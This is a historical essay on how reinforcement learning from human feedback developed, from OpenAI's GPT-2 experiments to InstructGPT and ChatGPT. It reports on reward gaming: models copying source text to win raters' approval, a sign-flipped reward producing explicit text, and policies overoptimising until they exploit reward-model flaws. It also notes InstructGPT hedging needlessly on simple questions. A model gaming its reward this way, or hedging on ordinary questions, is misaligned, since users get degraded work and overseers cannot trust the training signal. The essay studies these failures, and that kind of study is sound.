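After the Atari and robot experiments, Christiano wanted to try the method on language. He recalled in 2023 that he had planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and to have an early prototype of something more ambitious by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected.

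Christiano started in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, later first author on the paper for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They built a prototype on LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Christiano thought the prototype wasn't promising enough to scale up. Transformers, the type of network behind every GPT model, had not yet come out.

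Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. Christiano recalls that Irving was more convinced than he was that language was the most important area to study. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

### Why a safety team chose language

Christiano expected simple RLHF to run into trouble because it depends on people's ability to judge the results. A person can see whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but not whether a long computer program is safe to run. In 2018 safety researchers published several proposals for helping people judge such work.

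In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Suppose someone asks whether a 5,000-line program is safe. One system says it is, and the other replies that line 3,212 copies the user's passwords to an outside address. The judge could not have checked the whole program but can check that line. Training rewards the system that convinces the judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent. The method fails if a system can win with a falsehood that the judge can't detect.

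Jan Leike, at DeepMind, and five co-authors proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People first use RLHF to train assistants on tasks they can judge, such as summarising one chapter of a book. The assistants then help people judge work on a harder task, such as summarising the whole book, and those judgements train the next system. A third proposal, amplification, developed the plan in Christiano's ALBA. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of an AI system, and the system then trains on the person's answers.

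In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that working on language mattered for safety because amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all require people and AI systems to communicate, and people communicate complex ideas in natural language. An Atari agent can't take part in these schemes, because it can't explain a move or answer a question about one. They admitted that language models were unlikely to be ready for the schemes in full, but cited a 2019 experiment in which debaters who quoted from a source text already improved a question-answering system.

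The three proposals came out between May and November 2018, before GPT-2, so the safety researchers' reason for wanting language models didn't depend on the models' later commercial success. They were less accurate about when the schemes would become practical. Christiano has since said that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on a mid-sized GPT-3 model, and that he was wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

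### Teaching GPT-2 from comparisons

GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages, so it would continue any text it received. Ziegler and colleagues used a version with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, for four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, one task each.

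For each passage, GPT-2 wrote four versions, and a worker hired through the company Scale AI picked the best. Offering four made better use of the time the worker had spent reading the passage. Judging text requires knowledge of language, so the reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to four options. The probability that the worker picks A is exp(r_A) divided by the sum of the same term for all four. If the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the predicted probability that the worker picks the highest-scoring version is 61%.

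Ziegler and colleagues had first asked workers to rate samples from 1 to 10. Good workers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted during training because they adjusted to the changing quality of the samples. About four years earlier, in "Efficient feedback", Christiano had given much the same reason for preferring comparisons.

### A penalty for drifting

Reinforcement learning can destroy a language model's ability to write fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues showed this in a test where the reward came from a program instead of human raters. The program had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. When trained without any constraint, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the program scored highly.

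They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, an idea they took from Natasha Jaques and others, who had used it to train models on music and dialogue. The policy's reward for writing text y in response to passage x became

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the policy now writes y, ρ is the probability that the original model would have written it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

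For the news summaries, β was 0.1. Suppose the original model would write a certain summary once in a million tries, the policy now writes it once in a thousand, and the reward model scores it at 2. The ratio is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is 6.9, which multiplied by β gives a penalty of 0.69, so the policy receives 1.31. If the policy later writes the same summary once in ten tries, the penalty rises to 1.15 and the reward falls to 0.85. Because the reward for a summary falls as the policy writes it more often, the penalty encourages variety. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score.

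Ziegler and colleagues worked out that a perfectly trained policy under this rule would multiply the original model's probability for each text by exp(r/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. If two texts were equally likely under the original model and one scores a point higher, it becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as probable when β is 0.1. β therefore determines how far training relies on the reward model's scores. Their real policies fell well short of the ideal policy after two million attempts, though longer training closed most of the gap.

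In the two style tasks, the program adjusted β during training to hold the average log ratio at a target, which was 10 for happy continuations. Each continuation had 24 tokens (words or parts of words), so at that target the policy was typically about 1.5 times as likely as the original model to choose each token it wrote.

### Results on style

The style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons. Workers preferred the trained policy's happy continuations to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Increasing the number of comparisons to 10,000 or 20,000 made little difference. Unlike the 2017 agents, the policy did just as well when workers made all their comparisons before training began, using only the original model's text.

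In one passage, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model mostly continued with plain dialogue, such as an officer asking whether he could help. The policy trained for happiness had the constable stand up and smile, obviously pleased to see them.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 against a hand-picked substitute for human judgement, the program that had learned from Amazon reviews. This was the most useful comparison for Christiano's original argument. Positive product reviews were a poor guide to whether a story was happy, and workers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices over this one 77% of the time.

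### The models that learned to copy

Training models to write summaries was harder. The main models used 60,000 comparisons, and the workers had to keep judging new samples throughout training. They preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles.

But the same workers also preferred a trivial program that copied the first three sentences of the text. The program narrowly beat the trained model too, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news. The trained model had mostly learned to copy as well, though it was more selective about where it copied from. If a Reddit post began with "hi" or "hello", for example, it almost always skipped the greeting.

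The table shows the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source text and how many of 30 summaries OpenAI's researchers judged accurate. Both measurements come from *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the work.

| Model | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-2 | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
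| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues gave was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They instructed workers to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, but did not mention copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied by chance, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced the copying. The models that wrote their own sentences often swapped names or ran separate facts together.

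This doesn't explain why workers preferred copied sentences to good summaries written by people, which the researchers thought were accurate and gave a better sense of the whole. The researchers' other explanation was that workers wanted to finish quickly, and a worker can check very fast whether a sentence is a copy. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four samples about 60% of the time but with the workers only about 40% of the time. Random choice would give 25%.

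In 2016 Taylor and colleagues worried that a system might plagiarise a novel without its judge noticing. The workers rating GPT-2's summaries could see the copying and rewarded it anyway. As with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the reward model had correctly learned what its raters approved of, but they were approving of the wrong behaviour. The hand was easy to fix by adding a few white lines to the scene, but to fix the summaries, the researchers had to change how they hired, taught and supervised people.

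### A reversed sign, and weddings

While rewriting part of their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever the workers liked least. The bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Reversing the reward alone would normally have turned that penalty into a bonus and produced gibberish, but the two reversals evidently cancelled out for the penalty, so the model still wrote fluent English while being trained towards the worst possible score.

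The instructions had told workers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line, so that a labeller who saw something wrong could halt the training.

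The bug did no lasting harm, but the researchers thought it remarkable that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A reward model that has learned which outputs people prefer can also identify the ones they like least, so a single sign error can train a language model to produce those instead.

In a second anecdote from Christiano's time at OpenAI, the reward had the right sign but training still went wrong. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online post about odd behaviour in GPT models, OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a GPT model too hard for positive sentiment. Whatever opening it received, its story ended up at a wedding party. The plot usually got there plausibly, but in at least one case the model broke off the story and started a new one about a wedding.

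The post is a second-hand account, but Christiano explained the behaviour in the comments. The reward came from a weak predictor of sentiment, which was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding was therefore the highest-scoring continuation however the story began, and training led the model to settle on weddings without anyone choosing them as a goal.

### Summaries again, with better raters

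Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, September 2020), returned to Reddit posts with more careful raters and larger models. The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and were built in the style of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

Ziegler and colleagues had blamed data quality for the copying. In their system, workers usually had about half an hour to return each judgement, because training was waiting for it, and the researchers often noticed bad work only after the run had ended. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches. They gave the workers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular comments on their work. On a sample of summary comparisons,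 workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The training followed a fixed order that later became standard:

1. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.
2. Workers compared pairs of summaries from the models and from the original posters. OpenAI released 64,832 of these comparisons.
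3. A reward model, starting from the fine-tuned model, learned to predict the workers' choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the policy against the reward model, with the same kind of penalty for drifting as in 2019.

Workers then compared the models' summaries with the Reddit users' own. They preferred those from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better still. Its summaries were longer than the Reddit users', which might have raised its score, but its win rate was still about 65% after the researchers corrected for length. Workers gave 45% of its summaries full marks for overall quality, compared with 23% of the Reddit users' summaries.

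The models also summarised news articles well without having trained on any. The Reddit-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were much shorter.

The comparison with a model ten times as large made RLHF look economical, since a larger model costs more to train and run. But workers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, whereas people in 2017 had needed about five hours to train an Atari agent. The reinforcement learning for the larger RLHF model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days.

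A more serious objection to the comparison is that the supervised models learned from summaries Reddit users had written quickly and for free, while the feedback models also learned from closely monitored paid work. A fairer test would have spent the same money on paying people to write excellent summaries for the supervised models to imitate, which Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged they could not afford. Their result shows that feedback beat the examples they had, but not how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much came from paying for better human work. That question matters for Christiano's later claim that good example dialogues would have done almost as much for ChatGPT.

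### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on its own. They asked workers to improve summaries with the smallest possible changes. The larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which other workers preferred it. When the researchers swapped the people in a summary, reversing who had done what to whom, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

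The reward model favored longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

To see how such errors affected the summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of the reward model, each with a different penalty for drifting from its starting point. A weaker penalty lets the policy drift further to get a high score. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training people liked them less, even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more. With the most training, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Ibarz and colleagues had found the same overoptimisation in Atari games.

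One of the policies had drifted to an average log ratio of 250. Since a summary had at most 48 tokens, the policy was typically more than 180 times as likely as its starting model to choose each token it wrote, compared with about 1.5 times for the happy stories of 2019. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, almost all of its summaries followed one template, with invented spellings such as "postponees", and one ended with "pls halp". The post also said the template worked surprisingly well for compressing almost any request for advice, which may explain its high scores.

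Hand-written measures failed in the same way, and sooner. Researchers had usually scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries for each post and kept the one that scored best on either ROUGE or the reward model. Choosing by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries earlier than choosing by the reward model did, and at a much lower quality. ROUGE also became less accurate as the models improved. It agreed with workers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the feedback models' summaries.

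### Stated motives in 2019 and 2020

Both papers qualify as safety-motivated work. Ziegler and colleagues called reward learning for language "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". OpenAI added that reward learning would let training take account of criteria such as "don't lie". Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated in part by "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". They reasoned that a false summary is easy to spot and does little damage, but that more powerful systems will make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

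Both teams wrote openly about uses of the work beyond safety. Ziegler and colleagues called it important "both from a capability and safety perspective", and gave dialogue as their capability example. They wrote that the goal of a conversation is difficult to define without the person taking part, and that a model that has only imitated examples is likely to go astray in a long conversation. Stiennon and colleagues put dialogue first in a list of tasks that could use their method, and warned that someone could use it to build models that manipulate people or make them dependent. Neither paper predicted a popular chatbot, but the researchers had clearly seen by 2019 that RLHF would suit one.

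They were also not alone. Both papers cite other groups that were using human feedback in translation, dialogue and summarisation at the same time.

### Shared people and machinery

The researchers who worked on human feedback often also built the larger language models. For each feedback paper, the table counts the authors who also wrote the GPT-2 paper, which had six authors, or the GPT-3 paper, which had 31.

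| Feedback paper | Authors | Also on GPT-2 | Also on GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games and robots, 2017 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-2, 2019 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Summaries, 2020 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

Dario Amodei co-wrote all five papers. Tom Brown co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 feedback papers and is the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Christiano and Irving are not authors of either GPT paper.

Stiennon and colleagues thanked four people for training and evaluating their starting models, and those four are the first four authors of the GPT-3 paper. The seven people they thanked for help with computing infrastructure and software for graphics processors are also GPT-3 authors. This overlap shows that the feedback team didn't simply take a finished model from elsewhere in the company. It doesn't prove that the two groups shared motives, since a paper with 31 authors includes people with many interests.

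Christiano recalled that the first language project required "building significant infrastructure for scaling and working with language models", because it ran in parallel with GPT-2. OpenAI therefore also learned some things about handling large models from a project with a safety purpose, though he doesn't say how much of the infrastructure the GPT teams went on to use.

### What Amodei has said since

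Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He has since made a much stronger claim about motives. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, which the company filmed some time after a White House meeting in 2023, he said that RLHF on top of language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". He explained that the earlier models hadn't been smart enough for it.

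Another founder immediately added that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI because the team thought forecasting AI trends would help people take those trends, and safety, seriously. Amodei answered "Correct." A third founder remembered being excited about language models because they would have to absorb the unspoken knowledge that people share, at a time when many expected powerful AI not to understand human values. If all these accounts are true, RLHF was not the only reason.

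Amodei described the priorities differently in an interview with Fortune (2023). He said that his group at OpenAI had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that language models would keep improving almost without end as developers added computing power, and that scaling alone would not be enough. In this account, the belief in scaling is separate from the need for something like RLHF.

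Some evidence fits the stronger claim that OpenAI scaled up its models for the sake of human feedback. Christiano and Radford's 2017 prototype gave disappointing results, while similar methods succeeded on GPT-2 and did better on larger models in 2020, so anyone who wanted to do RLHF on language had a good reason to want bigger models. But the feedback papers of 2019 and 2020 don't say that OpenAI had enlarged its models for this purpose. Ziegler and colleagues treated large pretrained models as a recent advance in the field that they could build on. The claim rests on recollections from after ChatGPT's release, by founders of a company that justifies itself by arguing that safety research requires building powerful models. They may well be remembering their own reasons correctly, but other people at OpenAI also wanted larger models, and GPT-3 would have needed their support.

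The link matters because building larger models may have sped up AI more than RLHF did, as Christiano believes. In defending his work on RLHF, he said the main argument that safety-motivated people had done harm was their involvement in training language models. He guessed "wildly" that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days, and that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in that period, but not the top ten.

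Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, took over the team. Christiano thought the summarisation method was close to ready for use in products, and some of the team had begun applying it to them. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, came to lead this group, which became a separate team.

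## InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2020–2022

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 through an API, which let a customer's software send text to the model and receive its continuation. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so a customer who typed a question might get back more questions. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, John Schulman recalled that customers had to write a very good opening, with some examples, before the model would do what they wanted. Ryan Lowe's group used human feedback to remove that need, and OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

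Lowe's group became a separate team but kept working with the safety researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described InstructGPT as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team and named Lowe and Leike as the team leads. Its 20 authors include four of the nine people who wrote the 2020 summarisation paper, among them Christiano, who had already left OpenAI to run the Alignment Research Center.

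Leike's researchers also began using recursive reward modelling, his 2018 proposal for helping people judge work too hard for them to check unaided. Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu gave examples in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). One model wrote chapter summaries that helped people judge its summaries of whole books. Another wrote criticisms of its own answers, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average.

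OpenAI put an early InstructGPT model, trained only on example answers, into its API in January 2021. Customers could try it on a web page called the Playground, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train later models on what they typed. Their requests then became most of the training data for the full method, so paying customers largely chose the tasks, which the researchers had chosen themselves in the 2017 and 2020 work.

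### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labellers, through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them about 75% of the time on flagging and ranking. As in the summarisation project, the researchers wrote detailed instructions for the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

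The work had three steps, and people supplied less at each one. The table gives the number of requests (prompts) used for training.

| Step | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | What people added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

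In the first step, labellers wrote the answers they thought the model should give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labellers also had to invent most of the requests, because customers seldom typed plain instructions into the ordinary GPT-3. They made up some requests freely and based others on the uses that people had described when applying to join the API's waiting list.

In the second step, the models wrote several answers to each request and a labeller ranked them. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,207 prompts could yield at least 199,000 comparisons. The reward model then learned from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula.

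Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model began to memorise answers when they shuffled all the pairs together, because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. They instead trained on all the pairs from one ranking at once. The model then had to process each answer only once, which reduced computation and made it better at predicting rankings it hadn't seen.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. The smaller model saved computing, and OpenAI had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

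### Reinforcement learning and the pretraining term

In the third step, the policy answered customers' requests and the reward model scored the answers. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and others had published in 2017. Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty for drifting that Ziegler and colleagues had used, but measured the drift from the supervised model. They then added one more term to what training maximised, the average of

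γ ln π(z)

over passages z from the text GPT-3 had originally learned from. Here π(z) is the probability that the policy gives to the passage, and γ sets the strength of the term.

The new term countered a loss of ability. Models trained without it followed instructions well but did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Suppose GPT-3 gave the correct next word of an encyclopedia sentence a probability of 50%, and reinforcement learning lowered this to 25%. The logarithm of the probability would fall from −0.69 to −1.39, and the new term would push the policy to raise it again.

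Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the drift penalty, which seems simpler. This reduced reward substantially and never fully restored scores on two of the reading tests. Mixing in text from GPT-3's original training restored much more of the lost ability without making labellers like the answers less. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on one test but still lagged on reading comprehension and translation.

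The InstructGPT researchers called such losses in performance an "alignment tax". If safer training made a model worse at tasks people cared about, companies would be tempted to skip it. Fixing the losses also removed a commercial objection to the method, so the safety researchers and the people selling the API both had reason to want the fix.

### A small model against a large one

In the best-known result, labellers preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when a good opening was added to GPT-3's prompts. To find that opening, Lowe and a colleague each spent an hour writing their two best attempts, and the reward model's scores determined which one was used.

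The test requests came from InstructGPT's own users, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with requests that customers had written for GPT-3. The results barely changed. They also hired labellers who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But all the labellers worked for OpenAI under its instructions, and the company's list of early customers had started with its own employees.

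In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and Leike explained that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by writing good prompts. The result therefore doesn't mean that the small model knew more than the large one.

Other ways of training models to follow instructions did less well. Researchers elsewhere had collected academic language tasks and added instructions to each, in datasets called FLAN and T0. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each dataset, and labellers still preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Most of the academic tasks were ones that a program can mark, such as classification. About 57% of customers' requests were for writing text or suggesting ideas, and only 8.4% were for chat.

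### Truthfulness and toxicity

InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, although the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When a task required the model to use only the text supplied, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

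InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text InstructGPT wrote much more of it than GPT-3 did. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotyping. InstructGPT was also better at following harmful instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues thought was perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

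This limitation came partly from the researchers' choice to have labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. In the final tests they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what they "really care about". They explained that training a model to refuse requests required difficult decisions, since whether a text does harm depends on how someone uses it, and they left those decisions for later.

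InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result. The researchers suspected that they had caused such hedging by telling labellers to reward humility. The model also sometimes accepted false premises, and when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

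### What it cost

Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a full day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Human labor was the larger expense. OpenAI estimated it at about 20,000 hours, compared with five hours for an Atari agent in 2017. At the US minimum wage, that would cost $145,000, and with screening and supervision the real cost was surely higher. It was still small compared with the cost of building a much larger model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was, for the moment, "more cost-effective than training larger models", at least for their customers' tasks.

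### Two motives in the same documents

The paper presents that conclusion as a lesson for alignment research. Ouyang and colleagues described the work as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions, and called RLHF "an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems", citing the 2018 proposals for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. They also admitted that improving current models meant "not directly facing" the problems that would arise only with superhuman systems.

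In OpenAI's announcement, Lowe and Leike wrote that this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research "to our product", and that InstructGPT was now the default model for API customers. In August 2022 Leike, Schulman and Wu called the API a useful place to do alignment research because it offered tasks "that our customers are willing to pay money for". They also hoped the results would persuade other companies to invest more in alignment.

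InstructGPT meets the test for safety-motivated work, though less clearly than the papers of 2017 to 2020. Preventing harm from advanced AI is among its stated purposes, but most of the paper is about making present models helpful, honest and harmless to their users. The August post warns more directly that advanced AI with the wrong goals "could pose substantial risks to humanity". It describes RLHF as unlikely to be enough to prevent this, and likely to weaken as models take on work that people can't evaluate.

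According to a footnote to the January announcement, OpenAI trained the models it sold on the same human data as those in the paper, using a "similar but slightly different training method". At least one model available in 2022, text-davinci-002, had supervised tuning without reinforcement learning. Customers' satisfaction with OpenAI's instruction-following models is therefore weaker evidence for RLHF than the controlled comparisons.

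### From a web-browsing model to ChatGPT

ChatGPT came from a different team. Schulman told Kara Manke in an interview for UC Berkeley that the 2017 paper by Christiano and others was the first version resembling what OpenAI now did, and that the safety team had done that work to align models with human preferences. He joined in around the time GPT-3 finished training. "I decided to jump on the bandwagon because I saw the potential", he said. He told Patel that GPT-2 hadn't quite convinced him, and that he moved his and his team's work to language models only after GPT-3.

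Schulman had already worked on WebGPT, a web-browsing model. Users want to ask follow-up questions, and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant, so the team decided to make the next version conversational. Google had already built chatbots called Meena and LaMDA. Schulman thought they were good at talking but mainly meant for entertainment, such as playing a character, whereas his team wanted a model that could help people with their code.

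The team built the assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. It could browse the web at first, but the team put less emphasis on browsing after finding that the model already knew so much. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was still the instruction-following models, because customers used those. When GPT-4 finished training that August, people at OpenAI were excited by the first versions tuned to follow instructions and forgot about the chat project for a while.

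OpenAI (2022) described the training in its announcement of ChatGPT. It used the same methods as InstructGPT and changed how people supplied the data:

1. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see suggestions from a model to help them write the assistant's part.
2. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue, mixed it with the new conversations, and fine-tuned the model on both.
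3. Trainers then chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them.
4. These rankings trained reward models, and PPO trained the chatbot against them. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

Schulman believed that the conversational format improved the labelling. Completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a vague task for both the model and the person judging it, but people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. As a result, the model's personality became more coherent and its answers better reflected its limits. Christiano's 2015 sketch had come close to this format.

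The raters also shaped the chatbot in ways nobody had planned. It had a habit of beginning answers with "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which the developers hadn't written in. Leike told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that this was one of the things the raters had ranked highly.

### Who made it

OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement credits 87 people in non-alphabetical order, with Schulman first. Ten of the 20 InstructGPT authors are on the list, but only Schulman and Jacob Hilton are among the first thirty names. Lowe and Leike come later. Of the 2017 paper's six authors, only Leike appears, since Christiano, Amodei and Brown had left OpenAI, and Legg and Martic were at DeepMind.

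The order of a list is weak evidence of who did what, but it agrees with Schulman's account. ChatGPT was mainly the work of a reinforcement learning team that took over the method and much of the data from safety researchers, a few of whom helped. Schulman is harder to place in either group, and he had also co-signed the August 2022 alignment plan.

### A research preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Schulman told Manke that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about it, because they already had the much stronger GPT-4. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who had tried the chatbot "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it".

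Willison (2023) quotes an account of the launch in which some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, with the highest guess at 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported that the number had reached 100 million by January, by some estimates. By then OpenAI also had a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, which was putting the technology into Office and Bing.

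Three months after the launch, Leike still couldn't explain ChatGPT's popularity. "Like, honestly, we don't understand," he told Heaven. Schulman pointed out that ChatGPT did about as well as earlier models on standard tests, but was easier to use and better at working out what people meant. It also made things up slightly less often, which he thought might have been enough for the public to find it useful. People disagree about how much of this ease of use came from human feedback and how much from the chat window and free access.

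Even on the eve of ChatGPT's release, the people who built it didn't predict that it would become a mass product. This counts against the idea that OpenAI foresaw the commercial payoff of learning from human feedback, although Ziegler and colleagues had named dialogue as a use for the method in 2019, and by 2022 OpenAI was selling models trained this way to businesses. ChatGPT's builders had a strong incentive to claim afterwards that they had predicted its success, which makes their surprise more believable.

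Training on human feedback, a method designed to make AI safer, helped OpenAI decide that ChatGPT was safe to release. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven that her colleagues didn't see the model as a completely new risk. GPT-3.5 was already in use, and ChatGPT had learned from human preferences to refuse many requests. Schulman said OpenAI released ChatGPT once its "limited evaluations" suggested the model was somewhat more factual and safer than others.

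### How other developers took it up

The developers who adopted the method before ChatGPT had close ties to the people who had worked on it, and Anthropic had the closest. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, were among its founders, and Amanda Askell moved there after working on InstructGPT. In 2021 Askell and colleagues proposed general-purpose language assistants as a way to study alignment. Anthropic then trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. Wolfe notes in *The Story of RLHF* that Anthropic repeated the reinforcement learning about once a week as new comparisons came in.

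Ouyang and colleagues, in turn, adopted the Anthropic paper's standard that a good model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

DeepMind had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving had since moved there from OpenAI. In September 2022, DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback that could also search the internet. When ChatGPT appeared two months later, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* pointed out its resemblance to Sparrow. Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind had not opened its chatbot to the public.

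Meta had no such tie to the researchers behind the 2017 paper. It released Llama 2 in July 2023, after ChatGPT had shown large technology companies what the method could help produce. Wolfe reports that Meta put the model through five successive rounds of RLHF, collecting new comparisons along the way. By then a developer could learn the procedure from published papers without hiring any of its inventors.

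This order fits the idea that the method spread first through people who changed jobs and later through publications and competition. Three developers are too few to prove it, and other companies may have tried the method earlier without announcing it.

### What remains of the method

Developers now use the term post-training for everything they do to a model after it has learned from raw text. Post-training has become more important. In 2024 Patel told Schulman that the current GPT-4 was rated about 100 Elo points above the original, so people comparing the two would prefer the newer one about 64% of the time. Schulman said most of the gain came from post-training. But post-training now includes several methods that replace parts of RLHF.

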